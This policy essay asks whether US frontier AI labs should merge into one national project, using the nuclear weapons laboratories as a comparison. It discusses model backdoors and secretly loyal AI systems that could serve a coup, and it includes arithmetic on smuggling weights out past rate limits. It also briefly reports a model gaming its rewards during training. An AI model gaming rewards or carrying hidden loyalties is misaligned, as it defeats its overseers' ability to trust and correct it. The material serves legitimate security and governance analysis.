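In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked whether the country still needed two nuclear weapons design laboratories. Rezendes (1992), in *Nuclear Weapons Complex*, called their facilities "deliberately redundant". Each laboratory had about 40 experienced designers and more than a thousand staff working directly on weapons research. The laboratories, which had a reason to make the savings look small, estimated that merging some of their functions would save $50 million to $100 million a year. That was less than 1 percent of the $12 billion annual cost of running the whole weapons complex.

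Two years later the Congressional Budget Office costed a bigger change, an option to move all design work to a single laboratory, probably Los Alamos. It was part of a package that would have saved $365 million a year from 1999, according to AIP's *CBO Paper Looks at DOE’s Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1994). The package would also have cancelled a large laser and ended testing at the Nevada site, so only part of the savings would have come from giving up the second laboratory.

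The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* describes how a government task force complained in 2005 of redundant facilities and "excessive competition". Physics Today quotes the task force's claim that the nuclear weapons laboratories sought duplicate research money "in the fear that one laboratory may become superior". People who worry about races between AI labs have a similar concern.

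A second AI lineage would require dividing the project's chips between two teams training frontier models, whereas a weapons laboratory can keep a small group of designers and share some large facilities. With an even split, each team would have half the computing power that a single team would have. The project could give the second team less, but that team's models might then fall too far behind to be a useful comparison or replacement.

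### Two laboratories under one government

Los Alamos and Livermore were never independent in the way Google and OpenAI are. The University of California managed both for the Atomic Energy Commission, as Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998) notes. Both designed weapons for the same armed forces and depended on Congress for money. Each could tell the government that the other's calculation was wrong, but neither was well placed to challenge a decision the government had already made.

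The nuclear case gives critics of a merger only limited support. Livermore protected the country against technical errors at Los Alamos, but much less against bad judgement in Washington, and the government could have closed either laboratory.

Supporters of a merger can reply that the government could keep separate AI teams, just as it kept two laboratories going for decades even when auditors and advisers suggested combining their work. The two laboratories also share classified results with each other in a way that competing companies don't. Two teams inside a national project could examine each other's training data, logs and unreleased models, none of which OpenAI could inspect in 2025.

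The teams would have to stay different to catch each other's failures. The National Academies reports a concern that Los Alamos and Livermore were losing their independence as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share computer codes. A merged AI project would face the same pressure from the start, because sharing data and code is one of the main ways a merger saves money.

### Secrecy and silence

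Cross-checking between companies covers less of the danger as they do more of their important work internally. Competitors can't test the leading labs' strongest models because those models are unreleased. METR sometimes can, but only if the company agrees.

A national project would probably be more secretive still. Secrecy doesn't rule out outside review, since British experts with the right clearances took part in reviews at the nuclear laboratories. But it reduces the number of possible reviewers and lets the project choose them. The National Academies warns that a panel of only insiders can be too close to a programme to see its subtle weaknesses.

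Rivals may also keep quiet about what they find. A lab that exposes a flaw in a competitor's model may have the same flaw in its own, and can expect the competitor to look for it. The news might bring stricter rules for the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish unflattering results about each other, but they had agreed in advance to do so, and neither found anything disastrous. Nobody knows whether a lab would be as open about a discovery that could halt its own work too.

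A merger would remove these commercial reasons for silence and add legal ones. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a classified model could legally tell only people with clearance, many of whom would work for the project or the officials in charge of it.

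## Is one weight store safer than several?

The secrecy that would make a national project hard to review might also help prevent theft. Aschenbrenner expected such a project partly because it would protect better against Chinese spies. But attackers may want to copy, corrupt or destroy a model's weights, and a single store doesn't protect equally well against all three.

### Theft, tampering and loss

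Stealing model weights means copying them, so the owner still has the model and may not notice the theft. The thief can then remove the model's safeguards and run it on any suitable chips, and nobody can take the copy back.

Tampering means changing the weights, or the data and code that produce them, while the owner still trusts the model. An attacker could plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents, or make a training run go slightly wrong for months. An employee could also tamper with the model, perhaps to give it a secret loyalty.

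Loss means the owner can no longer use the model because someone has wiped the weights, cut the power or bombed the data centre.

| Failure | Effect of keeping more copies | Effect of having more labs |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | More places to steal from | More owners to rob, some of them careless |
| Tampering | An old copy may predate the damage | Another lab may have a clean model |
| Loss | A spare copy replaces the lost one | Another lab can carry on |

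A lab that stores copies of its weights at three sites can lose two and continue working. It can also use old copies to undo some kinds of damage. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards during training, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Nobody had attacked the model, but a lab could recover from sabotage in the same way if it knew when the sabotage had started.

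Every copy of the weights is also another place to steal them from. One of Anthropic's defences is a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and a thief can smuggle one megabyte per second out of a data centre without setting off an alarm. Stealing the weights would take 23 days. If ten data centres hold the model and the thief can get into all of them, taking a different tenth from each at the same time cuts this to just over two days.

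A national project couldn't keep its weights in a single locked-away copy, because a model does useful work only when its weights are loaded onto chips. If the project ran its model in ten data centres, it would have ten copies to guard, as a company would. A merger would, however, put every copy under one owner and one set of access rules, which could help. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, labs have sometimes kept weights on researchers' own laptops, and one strict rule could end that everywhere.

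MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among nine countries, any six of which could unlock them, is meant to protect against both theft and loss. A thief would need six parts, and a saboteur would have to destroy four. If each part independently has a 10 percent chance of being stolen and the same chance of being destroyed, the chance that a thief gets enough parts is about 1 in 16,000, and the chance that the countries can no longer unlock the weights is about 1 in 120. For a single store with the same weaknesses, each chance would be 1 in 10. These figures cover stored weights but not a running model.

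### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies how attackers might reach a model's weights and which attackers could use each method. Irregular, a co-author's security company, counts 38 distinct methods in its summary of the same name. The scale has five levels of protection, each designed to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

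| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The attacker's assumed resources increase sharply between the upper security levels. Nevo and colleagues describe the level 3 attacker as roughly ten experts with several months and $1 million to spend, and the level 5 attacker as about a thousand experts with several years and $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, adds that these attackers may be years ahead of publicly known techniques.

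Whether a lab's security level is adequate therefore depends on who wants its weights. Level 3 might be enough for a company whose most likely thief is a criminal gang, but far too low for a national project that China had made its top intelligence target.

### Where the leading labs stood in 2026

Security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, called this "well below what you need" against a country like China. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

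However, Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. The report put both groups outside the scope of the company's protections, which covered cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access and hourly logins for the most privileged cloud accounts. In the public version of its report, Anthropic blacked out the caveats it had attached to six of the ten.

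The company made security a priority that year. In April it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Labs have also recruited people who know how spies work. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

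That same April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have stopped them from using the model if they had copied the weights.

A merger wouldn't raise these standards by itself. The project would inherit the companies' staff, software and data centres, and the government would have to rebuild much of their security while the project kept working. The government also has options other than taking over the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and should be required to.

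### One robbery or three

The commenter who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn applied similar reasoning to theft. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single national project. With three labs, the attacker has to divide its resources and may care less about each target, so its chance of stealing from any given lab falls to 33 percent. But because it gets three tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent.

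The commenter admits making these numbers up, but they illustrate what separate labs would have to achieve. To match the single project's 50 percent, each of the three labs would need to keep its own risk to about 21 percent. But if a merger provoked attacks strong enough to raise the project's risk from 50 to 70 percent, the advantage of merging would disappear.

The commenter also expected some labs to be more careless than others. If the three labs' risks were 10, 20 and 69 percent, the average would still be 33 percent, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 78 percent. A thief needs to breach only the weakest lab, provided its model is nearly as good as the others'. If one lab were far ahead, most of the danger would come from that lab, so closing the others would do little to prevent a serious theft.

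All this assumes that the labs' defences fail independently. They may not, since labs rent computers from the same few cloud companies and use much of the same software. Anthropic's security standard does not cover attacks by state programmes or about ten other groups with comparable resources, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes whether Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, could count among the ten. A corrupt technician at a cloud company with several AI customers might be able to reach more than one lab's weights.

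Suppose a shared weakness has a 20 percent chance of exposing all three labs at once, and each lab's total risk remains 33 percent. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Arrangement | At least one store robbed | Every store robbed |
|---|---|---|
| One project at 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three labs at 33%, independent | 70% | 4% |
| Three labs at 10%, 20% and 69%, independent | 78% | 1% |
| Three labs at 33%, with a 20% shared weakness | 53% | 20% |
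| Three labs at 33% that always fail together | 33% | 33% |

If three separate labs share a weakness, the merged project loses most of its advantage against theft, because attacks on the three labs will tend to succeed or fail together. Shared weaknesses are still undesirable. The calculation holds each lab's risk at 33 percent, but in practice attackers will work harder to find a flaw that gives them access to every lab.

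The middle column matters most for theft, since one stolen frontier model may be enough to do great harm. The last column matters more for sabotage. If the table showed the chances of destruction instead, the country would have a 50 percent chance of losing all its models with one project and a 4 percent chance with three independent labs. A merged project could get some of the same protection from backups, but it would have more copies to guard.

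### What Hadshar and Davidson reply

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have more money than any one lab and could draw on the government's best security. But they expect it to attract stronger attacks. China would infer from a merger that the US considers AGI decisive and intends to dominate, so it might try much harder to steal from the project than from companies with equally capable models.

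The attacks might also come sooner, before the project finished building its defences. Another commenter on Forethought's post objected that early models aren't worth much to a thief, so an early theft would do little damage. Hadshar granted this might be true, but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous.

Size also matters, because some weaknesses, such as having separate security systems, grow with the number of labs, while others grow with the number of people and buildings. Hadshar imagines the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000 because it wants to beat China. If each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy rises from 26 to 63 percent. The other commenter pointed out that if the total size stayed the same, a merger would leave less to defend,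 because engineers would check one set of software libraries instead of three. So this reply depends on the merger also being an expansion, as Aschenbrenner's trillions of dollars imply.

Hadshar and Davidson also think the government could protect several labs. Hadshar expected it could provide level 4 security, and maybe level 5, to two to five projects. She and Davidson admit they aren't security experts.

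Even if Hadshar is right, a single project would still be less likely to suffer a theft than several equally protected labs. If good security cut the risk to 15 percent per target, three labs would face a 39 percent risk of at least one theft. At 2 percent per target, they would face a 6 percent risk. The gap shrinks as security improves, and Hadshar argues that several labs need to be secure enough, not as secure as one project. For a country willing to accept a 6 percent risk of theft, the other arguments about a merger could easily matter more than the four-point difference.

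She and Davidson conclude that a merger may be better at stopping proliferation in general than at keeping the weights from China, which is the threat its supporters mention most. A merger would improve security but also increase the motive to steal the weights. Criminals and poorer countries would probably give up on a well-guarded national project, so fewer groups would end up with dangerous models. China has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

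### What spies took from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had the guards, fences and censored mail that a national AI project might have, and the Soviet Union still learned how to build the plutonium bomb. General Groves tried to limit each worker to the facts the job required. Los Alamos was a partial exception because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the scientists needed to discuss the design problems freely to solve them.

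The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission. Groves had relied on the British to vet him. Fuchs worked in New York on uranium enrichment before moving to Los Alamos in 1944, where he studied implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, volunteered information about implosion. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there, supplied rough sketches of parts. The three worked independently, which made their reports more valuable because Soviet scientists could check one against another. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent whom the US Army had drafted, worked at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio that prepared polonium for the bomb's trigger.

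The spies had passed the project's checks and had jobs that gave them access, so none of them had to break in. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb, and he confessed in January 1950.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union, but one to two years is a common estimate. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, which limited the time saved. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would skip most of the equivalent work and need only enough chips to run the model.

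Klaus Fuchs and other Manhattan Project spies stole knowledge, and AI labs could lose theirs the same way. RAND followed its work on weights with a study of the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A lab can gather its weights in one place and lock them up, but know-how exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A merger would pool the companies' secrets, so one spy on the staff could learn what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each discovered. At present a spy at one company learns mostly about that company, although staff who change employers bring some knowledge with them.

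This history is evidence against treating government control as a solution to espionage. It doesn't show that separate programmes would have kept their secrets better, since the Soviet Union could have recruited spies in each.

### Parts made in China

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined how a foreign power might steal from or disable an American project. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and people who had run government hacking campaigns. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

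The concern about tampering starts with the supply chain. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and a manufacturer could modify many of these to spy on a data centre or disable it. A project that used ordinary parts could therefore install compromised equipment itself. Moving the factories to the United States would take years.

Separate labs buy from the same suppliers, so compromised hardware is a common-cause failure that having several labs doesn't remove. A national project could do better if it built a new data centre from parts it had checked, as Harris and Harris recommend. But a government that merged the labs in response to a sudden crisis might not have time for that, and would put all its frontier training on the hardware it already had.

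They also describe how theft and sabotage could work together. In their scenario, China steals what it needs to reproduce the work of an American lab that is close to superintelligence, secretly disrupts the lab so that it stalls, and has its own companies finish the work. If there were several American labs, China would need to steal from only one, but it would have to slow down every lab that was close behind. If there were a single national project, China could direct both the theft and the sabotage at the same target.

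Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version is partly redacted, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims. Harris and Harris also want the government to disrupt foreign projects, which makes a race more likely. Their account of the supply chain is easier to accept than their claim about universal penetration, because nobody disputes that many of the parts come from China.

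### A project that invites sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would try to stop it. They reason that a rival would face disaster either way. If the project succeeded, its owner could overpower everyone else, and if the owner lost control of its AI, everyone might die.

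Hendrycks and his co-authors think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it. The project would need enormous buildings and power supplies, which satellites could find. A rival could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack power plants or the data centres themselves. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

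Backups of the weights would let a project restore a deleted model, but they would help only a little against the most violent of these attacks, which could destroy 100,000 chips. If the project had put most of the country's computing power on one site to do the largest possible training run, that site would be a single point of failure even with ten copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

Hadshar agreed with one commenter that stopping a single project is potentially much easier than stopping many at once. That would be as useful to a foreign government that wanted to force a pause as to an American president who wanted one. Forethought also gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, though separate labs depend on Taiwan too.

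The argument is weak in assuming that rivals would know when to act. Progress in AI can come from better algorithms, which satellite images can't show, so a government might wait too long for certainty, or it could act on a guess and start a war over a project that was years from success. Several companies racing towards superintelligence with official support might alarm Beijing as much as a merger would. The threat of sabotage is therefore an argument against any open bid for dominance, and it applies to a merger mainly because a merger would make such a bid harder to deny.

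### Leaks that need no break-in

A rival can also obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on that model's answers and any visible reasoning. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies accused six companies of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

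Level 5 security for the weights would not stop distillation, because distillation doesn't require access to the weight store. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but the copier owns it outright.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts that clearly improve another model at risky work such as hacking. To make its transcripts less useful, the company shows users summaries of a model's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites much of the text between the steps of a task. Test models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts improved less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company doesn't yet consider these defences highly robust against a determined attacker.

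A merged project could reduce this leak by selling access to fewer people, or by not selling it at all. With separate labs, a distiller blocked by one company can turn to another, and can combine the strengths of several models. But if the project shared its models with many companies, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, each of those companies would be another source of transcripts.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, since a thief with the weights can avoid those restrictions. A national project that kept its best model entirely to itself would strengthen that incentive, because a foreign government that wanted the model's abilities would have few options besides stealing the weights or building its own model.

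## One chain of command or several

Guarding a model's weights protects them from thieves, but it doesn't constrain the people who have permission to use the model. The leaders of a merged project would decide when to train a model, when to release it and whose orders it should follow. Several companies now make these decisions separately, and any of them can get one wrong. An economic model from the 1980s helps show when several decision-makers are safer than one.

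### Either one or both

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; final version in the American Economic Review, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a "polyarchy", either of two firms can go ahead with a project alone, so one may accept a project that the other rejected. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher one, which must also approve them before they go ahead.

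Suppose each decision-maker wrongly approves a dangerous AI model with probability *f*, and their mistakes are independent. If either of two people can release the model alone, both must reject it to stop it, so the probability of release is 1 − (1 − *f*)². If both must approve, the probability is *f*². When *f* is 0.2, these probabilities are 36 percent and 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for one person deciding alone.

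The comparison reverses for a safe and useful model, which is more likely to be blocked when two people must agree to release it. If each person independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly blocking the model, it will be blocked 4 percent of the time when either can release it alone and 36 percent of the time when both must agree. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy, in which either person can approve a project alone, accepts more good projects and also more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

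| Who decides | Dangerous model goes ahead | Safe model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 20% |
| Two people, either can approve | 36% | 4% |
| Two people, both must approve | 4% | 36% |
| Five people, any can approve | 67% | 0.03% |
| Five people, three must approve | 6% | 6% |
| Five people, all must approve | 0.03% | 67% |

The better rule depends on the stakes. Let *a* be the share of proposed models that are safe, *B* the benefit of releasing a safe one and *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. With the error rates in the table, letting either of two people approve a release is better than requiring both when *aB* is greater than (1 − *a*)*H*. If 95 percent of proposed models are safe, this holds as long as a dangerous one does less than 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A model that could kill millions of people would probably do far more harm than that,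 in which case both people should have to approve it. Having one person decide alone always gives a result between the other two, so it is never the best arrangement unless a second opinion takes too much time or money.

A committee can reduce both kinds of mistake. In the table, five people deciding by majority make each kind only 6 percent of the time. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra evaluation uses resources.

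These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If two people's mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to agree lets a dangerous model through 12 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, requiring a second signature doesn't reduce the risk.

### Who could veto a dangerous model

Separate labs form a polyarchy, because none of them can veto what another does. OpenAI might decide that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to build, and Google could still build it. As in the unilateralist's curse, if five labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent.

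A merger would remove the other labs without giving anyone a veto over the project's director. If the director decides alone, the risk is 20 percent, as in the top row of the table. It falls to 4 percent only if someone else can veto the director's decisions, such as the board with binding authority that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and their mistakes are independent of the director's. If the director ignores a board that can only advise, the risk stays at 20 percent.

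A government can also require a second approval without merging AI projects, as in Bostrom's dual veto. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block model releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He expects many disputed judgements because risk assessment is still crude, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

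Suppose a government agency also errs 20 percent of the time, independently of the labs. A dangerous model would then get past both its lab and the agency 4 percent of the time. If five labs each proposed one, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent, which is close to the risk from a merged project with a single director. If each lab instead had a safe model, the chance that none was approved, leaving the country without a useful model, would be 0.6 percent. If the agency made the same judgement about all five models, the chance of a dangerous one getting through would fall to 13 percent, but the chance of no safe one being approved would rise to 20 percent. A merged project with two real decision-makers is better than either version at stopping a dangerous model, but it blocks a safe one 36 percent of the time.

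Command can also be divided in name only. The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, but Stan reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, also opened the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. If a merged project had a similar structure, a training run could have the approval of four officials and still depend only on the president's judgement.

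The quality of that judgement would change with each president. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presents a separate model in which the quality of managers varies more over time when a system is more centralised. A very capable leader makes good appointments throughout such a system, and a poor one can presumably do comparable damage. So a careful president might set up a merged project well and hand it to a careless successor a year later. With several companies, a change of president would affect the regulator but leave the labs' managers in place.

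### Sole authority

The American president can already order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how the president can do this from anywhere on Earth, accompanied by an aide with a briefcase and carrying a card that proves the president's identity. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit this authority when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. In some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person takes part in the decision.

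Gibbons points out that the head of an AI company is also one person making decisions that could eventually harm millions. The harm would be less direct than a missile strike, because it would usually come from people misusing a model after its release. But the comparison implies that no broad, accountable group makes these decisions now. A merger would replace several people, each with sole authority over their own company's models, with one person who had authority over all the models.

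If their only failing were honest error, the country might be better off with the one person, since the risk in the table is 20 percent rather than 67. Requiring two people to agree would be safer still, and the usual objection, that there isn't time, is weak for AI. A president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and could lose the chance by waiting for another official. A frontier training run takes weeks or months, so there is plenty of time for a second opinion. An emergency shutdown might be urgent, which is a reason to let any of several people stop a model but doesn't justify letting one person start it alone.

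Nuclear practice also shows that a system can divide authority among junior staff while leaving one person in charge at the top. Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based missile, which protects against a rogue officer but not a reckless president. A merged project could make the same mistake by requiring two engineers to approve every download of the weights while letting one leader decide what the model is for.

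### Secret loyalties

The economic model covers honest mistakes, but a leader might also want a dangerous AI system. A system with a secret loyalty serves a particular person or group while behaving normally in tests and everyday use. For example, military robots might pass every security test and obey their commanders for years, then help the head of the project that built them seize power.

Someone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group might not need anyone else's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI loyal only to that leader. The head of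 an AI project could secretly build personal loyalty into its systems. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.

A merger would make the second and third routes easier. As Forethought argues, fewer outsiders would be capable of exposing a hidden loyalty, and no Western rivals would push the project to sell its best systems.

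Rival labs may help less with detection than this suggests, because they couldn't test a military version of a model, and that version might have a secret loyalty that the public one lacks. It's also unclear how hard it would be to install such a loyalty, since secretly serving one person's interests through years of varied work is far more complex than the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

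Competing suppliers offer more reliable protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would be impossible after a full merger. Suppose each lab has a 5 percent chance of producing a secretly loyal model. If the armed forces use one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that all their AI is compromised. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14 percent, but the chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000. Using three suppliers is safer if the uncompromised systems could stop the compromised ones, though it also means that three lab leaders, rather than one, might be tempted to create a secretly loyal model.

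Competition can also weaken the protection it provides. Forethought argues that racing increases the risk of a coup as well as the risk of an AI takeover, because guarding against either takes time and money. An audit for secret loyalties might delay a release by a month, and a company whose rival is a month behind has a reason to skip it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. A merged project would escape the pressure from American rivals but not from Chinese ones.

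### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department tested whether a separate lab can refuse the government. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events based on the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

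The label also stops military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety and blocked the president's government-wide ban on its products.

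In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. The judges held that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance such risks.

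Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

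The dispute shows that a separate lab can refuse the government. The lab kept its terms, took the government to court and won one of two cases. Researchers inside a merged project would have no such contract to rely on and no company to sue on their behalf. They could resign or leak information, but the project would still have the model.

However, Anthropic's refusal couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying from its competitors. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a government that wants something from the labs needs only one of them to approve. If each of three labs would independently refuse an improper demand 60 percent of the time, all three would refuse only 22 percent of the time. The penalty also discourages other companies from refusing, because they know what they might lose. The main value of separate labs here may be that the argument took place in public, before judges, instead of between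 officials in the same chain of command.

The government also has a serious case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and many people who distrust Hegseth would object if a defence contractor they disliked set conditions on how the army could fight. The majority also worried that an overly restricted model might shut down without warning and cause an important operation to fail. That would be another kind of single point of failure, and buying from several suppliers would reduce the risk without forcing any of them to change its terms.

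### What a six-week delay bought

Anthropic also tried to slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone the run further if necessary.

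Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models could keep finding improvements. The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A merged project that delayed one run but continued its research might also gain little time, so the number doesn't prove that a single lab's caution is useless. The kind of delay matters a great deal. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used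 the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would gain about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Rivals limit how long one lab can delay a danger by pausing alone. Suppose one lab would reach a dangerous capability on 1 June and its nearest rival on 20 June. If the first lab stops all work for six weeks, it gets there on 13 July, but the rival still gets there on 20 June, so the country faces the danger only 19 days later than it would have. If the labs were merged into one project, the same pause would delay the danger by the full 42 days, unless a foreign lab got there first.

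A delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the lab's own model safer, which was Anthropic's stated purpose. It may also influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling new recruits to explain to the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did this, he writes, those companies usually became much more interested in the same practices. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and no competitor had announced a matching delay when he wrote it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs.

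Another reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why a lab might slow down a little but not stop. If its leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if they build it and 60 percent if anyone else does, dropping out looks like a mistake to them. But the leaders of every lab can believe this about themselves, and then no lab stops.

A merger would end competition among American labs and let the country use its whole lead over China to proceed cautiously. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Raschka's comparison of test scores suggests it may be shorter. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk from superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. If Lifland is right, even a merged project with a cautious director and a real second veto would run out of time without an agreement with China.
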